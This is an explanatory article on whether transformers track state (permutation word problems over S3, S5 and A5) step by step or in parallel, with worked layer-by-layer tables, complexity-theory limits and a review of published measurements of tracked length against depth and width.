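# How to tell whether a transformer tracks state step by step or in parallel

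## State tracking and the limits set by a transformer's layers

State tracking means working out the current state of something that changes, given its starting state and a list of the changes. Examples include following a chess game from its written moves and reading a warehouse log to find out which item is now in which slot. Most of what follows uses a smaller example, in which three objects start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, swapping the last two gives BCA, swapping the first two again gives CBA, and moving the last object to the front gives ACB.

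A person would do this by holding the current row in mind and changing it four times. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, instead takes in the whole list of changes at once and passes it through a fixed stack of layers, each of which processes every item at the same time. Researchers can still train a transformer to report the right final order, but they can't tell from its answer whether it applied the changes one after another, merged them in groups, or used some shortcut.

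*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model usually reads a single event correctly but has trouble composing events, because the state after each event depends on every event before it.

### Permutations and the word problem

The *state* is the situation after all updates so far. In the example, each update is a *permutation*, a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Composing two permutations means doing one and then the other, and the order can change the result. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

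In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write a permutation as a string of digits that gives each object's new place. For example, 213 sends the first object to place 2 and the second to place 1, and leaves the third in place. In this notation, the four updates above are 213, 132, 213 and 231. They write products in reading order, so a_0 a_1 means applying a_0 first and then a_1 (many textbooks do the reverse).

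A set of permutations is a *group* if composing any two members gives another member and every member has a partner in the set that undoes it. Composition is also associative, meaning the brackets in a product can go anywhere, so (a_0 a_1) a_2 equals a_0 (a_1 a_2). In the example, the second and third updates, 132 followed by 213, combine into the single permutation 231, "move the last object to the front". Applying 231 to BAC gives CBA, as the two separate steps did. The two updates can be combined without knowing the order of the row beforehand.

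The *word problem* of a group is the task of computing the product of a sequence of its elements. The product of the elements a_0 through a_t is a *prefix product*, written s_t, and it is the state at position t. Counting starts from zero, so s_t covers t+1 updates. Li and colleagues train their models to output s_t at every position, so a sequence of 100 permutations has 100 prediction targets, one for each prefix.

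Three groups come up repeatedly. S3 is the group of all 6 permutations of three objects, S5 is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, and A5 is the group of the 60 even permutations in S5.

"Even" here refers to *parity*. Any permutation can be built by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Moving the last of three objects to the front takes two swaps, from ABC to ACB to CAB, so 231 is even. The permutation 213 takes one swap, so it is odd. The same permutation can be built with more swaps, but its parity stays the same. Parities add up along a sequence. The four updates in the example are odd, odd, odd and even, so the final state must be odd. That state is ACB, which is one swap away from ABC. The order of the updates doesn't affect this sum, so a network can find the parity of the state by counting. For five objects, knowing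 the parity cuts the 120 candidate states to 60.

*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) describes a visual task based on A5. Lines cross a picture in stages, and each stage reroutes them by an even permutation of five rows. The model has to colour every line consistently from one side to the other, so the correct colouring is the list of prefix products of these permutations.

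Many real updates can't be undone, so groups don't describe them. Overwriting a variable, for example, destroys its old value. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) covers such cases with monoids, which are like groups except that updates need not be reversible, and ranks state-tracking problems by the algebra of their updates. At the easiest level, variables never change once written. The next level has variables that a program overwrites with given values, the third has variables that interact to a limited degree, and the hardest is unrestricted finite state tracking.

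Permutations are worth studying, even though logs and programs are messier, because a large family of problems can be rewritten as permutation problems on five objects. David Barrington proved this in 1986, and the family includes simulating any machine with finitely many states and evaluating true-or-false formulas. A model's limits on S5 are therefore relevant to these problems too. Those limits don't show which method a language model uses on ordinary text, and Li and colleagues leave that question open.

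### The grid of positions and layers

A transformer first turns each item of its input, called a token, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) defines the *residual stream* as the running total at one token position. It begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and every layer adds to it. The vector at position t after layer l is written h(t,l). These vectors form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top.

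Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets position t collect information from other positions, and in the models at issue here only from positions up to and including t. The feedforward part then transforms the vector at position t without looking anywhere else. What attention collects always comes from the layer below, so the whole layer has the form

h(t,l) = F_l( h(0,l−1), h(1,l−1), …, h(t,l−1) ),

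where F_l stands for whatever function layer l has learned. The vector h(t−1,l), the left-hand neighbour in the same layer, does not appear on the right. The network computes the two neighbours at the same moment, and neither can use the other's result. Information moves to a later position only by also moving up a layer.

Suppose a network computes each state from the previous one, s_t = s_{t−1} a_t. The first state, s_0, is just a_0, so it is available at position 0 before the first layer. Position 1 can combine it with a_1 in layer 1, and position 2 can use that result only in layer 2. In general, s_t is available at position t no earlier than layer t, so a twelve-layer network can get only as far as s_12, the state after the thirteenth permutation. One layer might perform several updates at once, for instance by collecting three permutations and looking up their product. That would raise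 the limit by a fixed factor, but the limit would still be proportional to the number of layers.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, treat this as a basic defect of the architecture, because every new input pushes the state further up the stack until no layers remain. They also describe a second problem that arises well before the layers run out. When a result first appears deep in the network, the shallow layers at all later positions cannot use it. Their example, from experiments by Lepori and colleagues on the language model Gemma2-9B, is a story about a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". In the shallow layers the word's vector is a mixture of the two meanings, and only deeper layers settle on the river bank. The shallow layers at later words therefore lack the settled meaning, and the model makes errors when it answers before that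 meaning is available.

This limit applies to a single forward pass, in which the model goes through its layers once without writing anything down. A model can get around it by writing its intermediate states out as text, which it then reads as new input at the first layer. This is part of what step-by-step "thinking" before an answer achieves. Repeating the same layers several times also adds depth, but Mozer and colleagues stress that the state still moves to a higher layer with each update, so a long enough series of updates will exhaust any fixed number of repetitions.

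A transformer's layers also limit how many dependent steps it can chain together, which is not quite the same as limiting the length of the sequence. Whether a long sequence needs a long chain depends on the group.

### Which groups fit into a fixed number of layers

For S3 it does not. Let r be the rotation that moves the last item to the front (231), and let f be the swap of the first two items (213). Every element of S3 can be written as k r moves followed by p swaps f, where k is 0, 1 or 2 and p is 0 or 1. These six combinations give all six elements. The group is easy because f r = r⁻¹ f, so moving a swap past a rotation reverses the rotation and leaves the swap unchanged.

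With this rule one can push all the swaps in a long product to the right-hand end. Each rotation changes sign once for every swap that came before it, so it keeps its sign if the parity so far is even and flips if it is odd. The product then depends on just two totals, the number of swaps modulo 2 and the signed number of rotations modulo 3 (a total "modulo 3" is its remainder after division by 3). The opening example works out like this:

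| Update | Row afterwards | Rotations k | Swaps p | Parity before the update | Signed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | BAC | 0 | 1 | even | 0 |
| 132 | BCA | 1 | 1 | odd | −1 |
| 213 | CBA | 0 | 1 | even | 0 |
| 231 | ACB | 1 | 0 | odd | −1 |

The swaps add up to 3, which is 1 modulo 2. The signed rotations add up to −2, which is 1 modulo 3. One rotation followed by one swap takes ABC to CAB and then to ACB, which is the right answer. The calculation never used the rows in the second column.

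In a transformer, every position could, in parallel, count the odd updates up to its own place and take the remainder modulo 2. Each position would then use that remainder to give its own rotation the proper sign, and a second count, modulo 3, would combine the signed rotations. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that seven layers of a slightly idealised transformer are enough to divide a number no larger than the current position by a fixed integer and obtain the remainder. The whole calculation therefore needs the same number of layers for ten updates as for ten thousand, which is what *constant depth* means. Li and colleagues sketch the argument in an appendix, where they write the rule as ab = ba⁻¹ for a swap a and a rotation b. This must be a slip, because a swap is its own inverse and the two would then commute. The correct rule is ab = b⁻¹a.

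The method works because S3 can be broken into two parts, parity and rotation, each of which can be computed by counting. Groups that can be broken into such parts are called *solvable*, and all of them have constant-depth solutions. S5 is not solvable. Parity can be separated out as before, but this leaves A5, which cannot be broken down further.

Two classes of problems from complexity theory, TC0 and NC1, show how this obstacle applies to transformers. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve using two-input gates and a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision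 can solve only problems in TC0. By Barrington's theorem, the word problem of S5, or of A5, is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. If such a transformer could solve the S5 word problem at every input length, every problem in NC1 would therefore also be in TC0.

The impossibility result for S5 and A5 remains conditional on the two classes being different. Nearly everyone in the field expects that they are, but the separation is unproven, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes. In April 2026, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) still listed it as a major open problem whether TC0 fails to contain even NEXP, a class that includes problems needing exponential time. An AI-written proof in November 2026 established that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but it provides no technique for separating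 the traditional classes, according to theorist Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

The result also concerns sequences of unlimited length, which no one trains on. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve any finite-state problem, including S5, if its depth grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. By their calculation, 32 layers suffice for inputs of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers for about 440,000. At the lengths people test, a transformer could therefore solve S5 without going one update at a time, and this would not contradict any theorem.

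### Why a correct answer leaves the algorithm open

Correct answers alone cannot show whether a transformer tracks state step by step or in parallel, because multiplication is associative. Every way of bracketing a product gives the same result, so a network that works from left to right and one that multiplies neighbours in pairs will agree on every sequence that both can handle.

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for S3 and for S5 and trained language models on them. Each model learned one of two mechanisms, and models whose training differed only in the order of the data sometimes learned different ones. Models of both kinds were essentially perfect up to some length near that of the training sequences, so testing their accuracy on sequences of 50 would not have distinguished them. Beyond that, accuracy fell steeply, but the cutoff came at different lengths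 for the two kinds, and in one kind the parity of the answer stayed correct for a while after the answer itself had gone wrong.

The algorithm matters in practice because it determines where the model will fail. A step-by-step solution fails beyond a length proportional to the number of layers, regardless of how much training data was used. Merging in groups handles much longer sequences with the same number of layers. A constant-depth solution for S3 has no such limit, although a trained version may still fail at lengths not included in its training data. Users can't infer from a test score at one length how much longer a sequence the model can handle.

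Testing longer sequences and examining the errors provides some of the missing evidence. The rest has to come from inside the network, mostly through two techniques. The first is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as s_t or its parity, from a model's activations (the vectors h(t,l)) while the model stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on sequences it was not trained on, the activations at that position and layer contain the quantity in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

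*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers replace some of the activations with those from another run and measure how the output changes. Li and colleagues, for example, run a model on two sequences that differ only in the first permutation, copy vectors from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and check whether the answer switches to the one for the sequence the vectors came from.

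## Four ways to compute the running state

We can specify a candidate algorithm for the word problem by listing what the vector h(t,l) holds at every position and layer. Li and colleagues describe four candidates this way: a sequential algorithm, an associative scan, a constant-depth solution (which they call "parallel"), and a parity-associative algorithm, which finds the parity early and uses a scan for the rest. All four are idealisations. Writing h(t,l) = 213 means only that one could read the permutation 213 from the vector, which in a real network will also contain much other information.

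One sequence of eight updates will serve for all four. Its first half is the opening example.

| Position t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a_t | 213 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 213 | 321 | 231 | 132 |
| Row afterwards | BAC | BCA | CBA | ACB | CAB | BAC | CBA | CAB |
| State s_t | 213 | 312 | 321 | 132 | 231 | 213 | 321 | 231 |

### One update per layer

In the sequential algorithm, each position keeps its own update until the state to its left is ready, and then multiplies the two. Position 0 has s_0 = a_0 from the start. For every later position,

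h(t,l) = a_t while l < t,

h(t,t) = h(t−1,t−1) h(t,t−1) = s_{t−1} a_t = s_t,

h(t,l) = s_t once l > t.

The table below shows the whole computation, with the finished states in bold.

| Layer | t=0 | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 | t=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **213** | 132 | 213 | 231 | 213 | 321 | 231 | 132 |
| 1 | **213** | **312** | 213 | 231 | 213 | 321 | 231 | 132 |
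| 2 | **213** | **312** | **321** | 231 | 213 | 321 | 231 | 132 |
| 3 | **213** | **312** | **321** | **132** | 213 | 321 | 231 | 132 |
| 4 | **213** | **312** | **321** | **132** | **231** | 321 | 231 | 132 |
| 5 | **213** | **312** | **321** | **132** | **231** | **213** | 231 | 132 |
| 6 | **213** | **312** | **321** | **132** | **231** | **213** | **321** | 132 |
| 7 | **213** | **312** | **321** | **132** | **231** | **213** | **321** | **231** |

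Each layer does one useful multiplication. In layer 5, for instance, position 5 fetches the state 231 from position 4 and multiplies it by its own update, 321, to get 213, while the rest of the layer only copies.

This staircase is the upward drift that Mozer and colleagues object to, and their argument holds whenever the network has to compute s_t from s_{t−1}. They concede that for some kinds of update, a whole run of steps reduces to a single function of the starting state and the inputs, which one layer may be able to compute. They also accept the proof that a logarithmic number of layers is enough for finite-state problems, but point out that it shows only that a solution exists, and training might never find it.

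### Merging neighbouring segments

The scan construction for transformers comes from Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They studied machines with finitely many states and used the word "shortcut" for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Their construction adapts a standard parallel algorithm that Hillis and Steele published in 1986. At every layer, each position takes the segment product it already has and multiplies it by the one that ends just before it:

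h(t,0) = a_t,

h(t,l) = h(t−2^(l−1), l−1) h(t,l−1) if t ≥ 2^(l−1),

h(t,l) = h(t,l−1) otherwise.

Suppose that after layer l−1 every position holds the product of its last 2^(l−1) updates. The left-hand factor then covers the 2^(l−1) updates before those, with no gap and no overlap, so after layer l the position holds the product of its last 2^l updates. Near the beginning of the sequence there aren't that many updates to cover. The segment then stops at a_0, and its product is s_t. Position t reaches this point after log2(t+1) layers, rounded up. (The rule that Li and colleagues print leaves out the rounding, which would leave position 2 stuck with a_1 a_2 for good.)

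| Layer | t=0 | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 | t=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **213** | 132 | 213 | 231 | 213 | 321 | 231 | 132 |
| 1 | **213** | **312** | 231 | 321 | 132 | 231 | 132 | 321 |
| 2 | **213** | **312** | **321** | **132** | 321 | 132 | 123 | 213 |
| 3 | **213** | **312** | **321** | **132** | **231** | **213** | **321** | **231** |

Position 7 starts with 132. In layer 1, it multiplies position 6's 231 by 132 and gets 321, the product of the last two updates. In layer 2, it multiplies position 5's 231 by 321 and gets 213, the product of the last four updates. In layer 3, it multiplies position 3's 132 by 213 and gets 231, the correct final state.

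The scan finishes in three layers where the sequential algorithm needs seven. It does more work, 17 multiplications against 7, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel, so the extra multiplications add no time. The gap grows with sequence length. A hundred updates take 99 layers sequentially and 7 by scan, and twelve layers are enough for 13 updates done sequentially or 4,096 done by scan.

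The two algorithms differ only in where they put the brackets, as *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, can compute ((g1 g2) g3) g4, while a deep feedforward network can compute (g1 g2)(g3 g4). The paper's pairwise version is a tree that produces only the final product. A scan is in effect many overlapping trees, one for each position, and a model that must report every prefix product needs all of them. Marchetti and colleagues built both solutions by hand and don't claim that training would arrive at either.

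The number of layers a merge needs depends on the construction. Liu and colleagues' construction needs only one. One attention head fetches the position's own vector, another fetches the vector 2^(l−1) places back, and the feedforward part composes the two. Positions are encoded as points on a circle, so looking back a fixed distance is a fixed rotation. But Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this construction has no residual connections, relies on unusual position encodings and needs different weights for every input length. Their own construction avoids these limitations but needs more layers. The figures quoted earlier, 107 tokens for 32 layers and about 440,000 for 80, work out to four layers per doubling of the input length. A trained model could therefore be running a scan without doubling its reach at every layer.

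### Maps and states

Only the bold entries in the scan table are states. The others are segment products, which are easy to mistake for states because both are written as permutations.

After layer 2, the entry at position 6 is 123, the permutation that leaves everything in place. It describes the combined effect of updates 3 to 6, which happen to cancel out and leave the row as it was after position 2. It does not describe the state, since the row at that point is CBA. Likewise, the 213 at position 7 is a map that turns the row after position 3 (ACB) into the row after position 7 (CAB). Changing the first update would change both rows, but the map would still be 213.

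In this example, no segment product matches the state at its position until the segment reaches a_0. This is partly luck, because with random updates from S3, a segment that doesn't reach a_0 matches the state about one time in six.

s_t is also a map, from the starting row to the current one, but it counts as a state because the starting row is fixed. Liu and colleagues make this explicit by placing an extra map in front of the sequence that sends every state to the starting state. The product of any segment that includes this map sends every state to the current state. They write a map as a list of destinations, so [1 1 2] sends state 1 to 1, state 2 to 1 and state 3 to 2. This is the same notation as 213 or 231, except that two states may share a destination, which lets the construction handle updates that can't be undone.

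The difference between states and maps also affects what information a network can discard. Suppose it only needs to track object A. A sequential algorithm can discard everything except A's current place, because that place and the next update determine A's next place. A scan can't do this. In the example, the first two updates combine to give 312 and the next two give 321, and both of these maps send place 1 to place 3. That isn't enough to determine where A ends up, because A is in place 3 when the second segment begins, and its final place depends on where that segment sends place 3. The map 321 sends it to place 1. If the second segment had been 312, which also sends place 1 to place 3, A would have ended up in place 2.

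Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, give the general rule. Any subgroup yields a partial summary that can be updated one element at a time, but only a normal subgroup yields one that can also be merged across segments. Parity can be merged because the parity of two combined segments is the sum of their parities. Zhang and Li caution that the rule limits what information each procedure can preserve but doesn't specify how a network would implement either one.

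### Constant depth, and parity first

In a constant-depth solution, h(t,l) = s_t at every position after some layer l_P, which is the same for every sequence length. The vectors' contents before that layer depend on the group, so no general recurrence describes them.

For S3 they would hold the two totals from the rotation-and-swap calculation. Six of the eight updates in the example are odd, so the final state is even. The signed rotations are 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 2, −1 and −1, and add up to −2, or 1 modulo 3. An even state with one rotation is 231, as in the tables. Position 7 gets its answer in the same layer as position 1, and no intermediate vector needs to contain an earlier state or a segment product.

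Liu and colleagues prove that constant-depth solutions also exist for solvable machines whose updates can't be undone. Parity alone takes a single layer in their construction. Attention averages over all the updates so far, which gives the share of odd ones, and the feedforward part turns the count of odd updates into a remainder. Updates that overwrite the state also require a memory unit that finds the most recent overwrite.

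The parity-associative algorithm splits each vector into two parts. The first, ε, holds the parity of s_t from an early layer onwards. The second, κ, holds whatever else is needed to identify the state, and a scan computes it:

κ(t,l) = comp( κ(t−2^(l−1), l−1), κ(t,l−1) ) if t ≥ 2^(l−1).

Li and colleagues leave the combining rule, comp, unspecified because the models they trained seem to represent this second part differently from run to run. For S3, comp can be addition modulo 3, once each position has used the parity before it to give its own rotation the right sign. At position 7 of the example, parity narrows the candidates to 123, 231 and 312. The signed rotations add up to −2 over the first four updates and 0 over the last four, so the last merge gives 1 modulo 3, which selects 231.

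This is an odd way to solve S3. Once the network has computed the signs, it could add up all the rotations at once, as the constant-depth solution does, and skip the scan. It can't do this for S5, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, but computing the parity early doesn't save any merging steps there either, because the 60 remaining candidates still require a full scan.

A network may compute parity because parity is easy to learn. Marchetti and colleagues prove that, in a much simpler two-layer network, training picks up the components of a group one at a time. It favours components that need few dimensions, and this bias grows stronger as sequences get longer. Parity needs only one dimension. Whether the same bias operates in a full transformer is an open question.

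### Several updates in one layer

If each layer handles k updates instead of one, the sequential rule for layer l becomes

h(t,l) = s_{k(l−1)} a_{k(l−1)+1} … a_t for k(l−1) < t ≤ kl,

and L layers reach kL + 1 updates. With k = 3, the eight-update example takes three layers, exactly as many as the scan.

This is still a sequential algorithm, because each layer starts from the last finished state and advances a fixed number of positions. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number of positions it covers, but squares the number a scan covers. For 100 updates, the k = 3 version needs 33 layers and the scan needs only 7. After layer 2, their vectors at position 7 also differ, holding the raw update 132 in the k = 3 version and the segment product 213 in the scan.

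A layer that doesn't use the group's structure has to treat every combination of one state and k updates as a separate case, so the number of cases grows exponentially with k. For S5, there are 14,400 cases when k is 1 and about 207 million when k is 3. Liu and colleagues exclude such solutions from their list of interesting shortcuts for this reason. Marchetti and colleagues find the same exponential growth in two-layer networks that multiply all their inputs at once. By their formula, 108 hidden units are enough to multiply two elements of S3, 2,640 are enough for four, and about 1.2 million are enough for eight.

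A less demanding method is to use four layers for a scan, so that every position holds the product of its last 16 updates, and then add one block of 16 per layer. Twelve layers in total would cover 144 updates, and no layer would multiply more than two permutations. In its later layers, this hybrid is sequential and the number of updates covered grows linearly. No theorem excludes it, but it's hard to see why training would settle on it, since a network that can merge two segments of eight could presumably also merge two of 16.

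Some trained networks do advance by fixed-size blocks of positions. The clearest cases are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), the models loop two or four layers to compute prefix products in S4 (the permutations of four objects), S5 and a 60-element group in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper's finding as a frontier that moves a fixed number of positions per loop, at a rate that depends on the training budget.

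Sesodia and colleagues found something similar in a different task, where a model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and has to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. A two-layer block that ran 16 times advanced about one hop per loop in two of the three training runs they examined. An eight-layer block that ran four times advanced several hops per loop, which let it finish eight hops within the four loops.

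Eight hops in four loops of eight layers is one hop for every four layers, so k is not large. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a two-layer block looped eight times advances mostly one node per loop on some inputs and mostly two on others, so even the faster rate is only one node per layer. The variation shows that k need not be constant within a single model. Both results are weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer does with the word problem, because the tasks involve following links rather than multiplying a list of permutations, and forcing a network to reuse its layers may well push it towards repeating one step.

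### Steps across layers and steps across written text

All of this concerns a single forward pass. "Step by step" often means instead that a model writes down its intermediate states and reads them back to get around the layer limit.

Even when a model writes out each state, it may not use that state to compute the next one. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that alternated updates with the resulting states. This format alone wasn't enough to make a model step through the updates, because it could ignore the written states and compute each new one from the updates with the same parallel shortcut as before. The models learned the step-by-step solution only when the training setup also biased attention towards recent tokens.

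*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) further distinguishes two ways a pretrained model could compute the state within a single pass. The model could update the state as it reads the story, or it could work through all the changes layer by layer at the last token, once the question is known.

"Sequential" in what follows always means sequential across layers, in one pass, with nothing written down.

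### The models that Li and colleagues trained

Liu and colleagues had already shown that shallow transformers can learn these tasks. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 updates from 19 different machines. For every machine, including S5 and A5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, although training was unstable. A 16-layer model that applied one update per layer would cover only 17 updates, so these models must have found a shortcut. Liu and colleagues looked at a few attention patterns but did not try to determine in general which shortcuts the models had learned.

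Li and colleagues studied that question using two families of openly available language models, Pythia and GPT-2, in several sizes. Some models were already trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights. The standard case was Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. They trained on 90% of the million sequences of 100 permutations, making 20 passes through them, and kept the rest for analysis.

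The model's input contains only the updates, never its own earlier predictions or the correct states, so predicting the state at every prefix doesn't require it to work step by step. Having a target at every prefix mainly stops the model from specialising in sequences of one length.

Across both groups, Li and colleagues' models fell into two clusters, one consistent with the associative scan and the other with the parity-associative algorithm. They found no evidence of the sequential algorithm, or of a constant-depth solution even for S3, where one exists. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the scan and Pythia models trained from scratch towards the parity-associative algorithm, while GPT-2 models split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained. Size made little difference. Training a model to predict parity beforehand pushed it into the parity-associative cluster.

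Near-perfect accuracy at lengths close to 100 rules out one update per layer in a twelve-layer network. Processing larger blocks would require at least nine updates per layer, and S5 has about 6 × 10^20 combinations of a state and nine updates. To test the algorithms further, Li and colleagues worked out a *signature* for each one, which is the pattern that probing the layers or swapping activations between runs should show if a model uses that algorithm. They then compared the trained models with these signatures.

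They warn that matching a signature is "necessary, but not sufficient" for implementing the algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated than any of the four sketches. For example, the hybrid with blocks of 16 would get every state right at length 100 in twelve layers, but anyone who examined only its first four layers would mistake it for a scan.

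## How the tracked length grows with the number of layers

The easiest signature to check doesn't require access to a network's activations. Researchers train models with different numbers of layers on the same word problem and measure each model's *tracked length*, written n*. This is the length of the longest prefix on which the model's state predictions stay at or above a stated accuracy. For example, if a model is at least 95% accurate on the state after each of the first 40 updates but falls below 95% after the 41st, its n* at a 95% threshold is 40.

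The algorithms imply different relations between n* and the number of layers, L. A sequential algorithm that handles k updates per layer tracks kL + 1 updates, so every new layer adds the same amount. In a scan, every merge doubles the span. If a merge takes c layers, and the network needs b further layers for other work such as locating positions, then

n* = 2^((L−b)/c),

with the exponent rounded down to a whole number of merges. Every c extra layers double n*. A constant-depth solution fails below a certain number of layers, and above it more layers make no difference, so n* then depends only on the lengths that training prepared the model for.

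The parity-associative algorithm needs as many merges as a scan, so it has the same n*. The two algorithms are identical on A5 because every element of A5 is even.

| Layers | Sequential, 1 update per layer | Sequential, 3 updates per layer | Scan, 1 layer per merge | Scan, 4 layers per merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 19 | 64 | 2 |
| 12 | 13 | 37 | 4,096 | 8 |
| 24 | 25 | 73 | 16,777,216 | 64 |

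A scan that uses four layers for each merge tracks shorter sequences than a method that makes one update per layer, until the network has 20 layers. A short n* in a shallow network is therefore not evidence against a scan.

### Merrill and Sabharwal's measurements on A5

Merrill and Sabharwal ran this test on A5, which has no constant-depth solution unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. They trained ordinary transformers, in which every layer has its own weights, with 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 layers. The width (the number of entries in each residual-stream vector) was 512 in every model. The models trained on 100 million sequences, with the correct state as the target at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal then measured accuracy at each position from 1 to 1,024, took n* to be the last position with at least 95% accuracy, and kept the best run at each depth.

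Training on long sequences from the start didn't work. The suspected reason is that later positions add mostly noise to the learning signal while the model still gets the early ones wrong. Training therefore began with sequences of length 2, and the length was repeatedly doubled up to a fixed maximum.

The best-fitting line was

L = 4.8 log2 n* − 15.8,

with an r² of 0.93 (an r² of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on the line). Solving for n* gives 2^((L+15.8)/4.8), so each extra layer lengthens the tracked prefix by about 16%, and 4.8 layers double it. The table converts the fit into lengths and sets them beside the length that Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem guarantees, 2^((L−9)/4) + 1.

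| Layers | n* from the fit | Average updates per layer | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 12 | 55 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 15 | 85 | 5.6 | 3 |
| 18 | 132 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 21 | 203 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 24 | 313 | 13.0 | 14 |

The guarantee comes from an explicit construction. At the start, every position is active and holds its own update. In each round, every active position multiplies its product by the one at the nearest active position to its left, and then every second active position switches off. The remaining positions hold products twice as long as before. A marker at the end of the sequence collects whatever is left over, and after about log2 n rounds it holds the whole product. A round takes eight layers if the network must reuse the same weights, mostly because it has to find whether a count is odd or even to decide which positions stay active. If each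 round can have its own weights, four layers are enough, which gives a total of 4 log2 n + 5 layers for n tokens, with the logarithm rounded up.

(The figures of 107 and about 440,000 tokens quoted earlier leave out that rounding. Counting whole rounds gives 64 tokens for 32 layers and 262,144 for 80.)

Merrill and Sabharwal note that 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the theoretical 4, and conclude that the models learned a construction of comparable efficiency, perhaps slightly more wasteful. But the theoretical construction would need 25 layers to track the 23 tokens that the trained models track with six. It also produces only the final product, whereas the trained models had to output the product of every prefix. So the trained models aren't using this construction, and they track far more tokens than the theorem guarantees for their depth. The fitted line can't hold for very shallow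 networks, because it implies that a network with no layers would track about ten tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a logarithmic number of layers is sufficient. Mozer and colleagues credit them with proving that it is also necessary, but the proof doesn't show this. There is a conditional result that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, but it leaves open how slowly the number could grow.

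The r² of 0.93 is also weaker evidence for exponential growth than it looks, because the logarithm of L is nearly a straight line in L between 6 and 24 layers. If n* were exactly proportional to L, or to any power of L, the same plot at these seven depths would give an r² of 0.96. The slope is more informative, because it rules out growth in proportion to L. Under proportional growth, n* would take about nine layers on average to double over this range, and Merrill and Sabharwal measured 4.8. However, a curve close to L^1.9 would produce the measured slope about as well as an exponential.

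Merrill and Sabharwal also varied the width, from 128 to 1,024, with the depth fixed at six layers. The fit was

n* = 7.2 log2 w − 41.7,

where w is the width, and r² was 0.98 on four points. Doubling the width adds about seven tokens, from 9 at width 128 to 16, 23 and 30. By this line, a six-layer network would need a width of about 11,500 to match the 55 tokens of a 12-layer network of width 512. To match 24 layers it would need a width of around 2^49. This agrees with their theorem that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in the input length.

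The width results also imply that the layers use fewer hidden units than they would need to look up the answer for each block of several updates. On A5, adding one update to the block multiplies the number of cases by 60, which is nearly six doublings. If each case took one hidden unit, doubling the width would add about a sixth of a token per layer, or about one token in total for a six-layer network, but it actually adds seven.

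### A second set of depths, and a different curve

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the same quantity in a study of chain-of-thought reasoning. Some of their models wrote no intermediate states and answered in a single pass, with the correct state as the target at every position. These models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and a width of 512, like Merrill and Sabharwal's, and trained on A5 sequences of a set length. The threshold was 90% accuracy at every position up to n*.

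With two layers, n* stayed near 8 however long the inputs were. With four layers it stayed near 30, and with eight it reached about 110.

Each doubling of the number of layers multiplied n* by about the same factor, as in a power law. The factor was 3.75 from two layers to four and 3.67 from four to eight, which gives exponents of log2 3.75 = 1.91 and log2 3.67 = 1.87. If growth were exponential, each added pair of layers would multiply n* by the same factor. Going from four layers to eight would then multiply it by 3.75 squared, or about 14, and an eight-layer model would track about 420 updates.

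| Layers | Measured n* | Power law, 2.17 × L^1.89 | Exponential, 4.18 × 1.52^L | Sequential, 11.9 L + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 25 |
| 4 | 30 | 29.8 | 22.5 | 49 |
| 8 | 110 | 110.4 | 121 | 96 |

Each curve in the table is the best fit of its kind, with the first two fitted to the logarithm of n*. The sequential curve fits badly because each model would need a different k, 3.5 with two layers, 7.3 with four and 13.6 with eight. The power law fits almost perfectly, but it has two free parameters and is fitted to only three rounded points.

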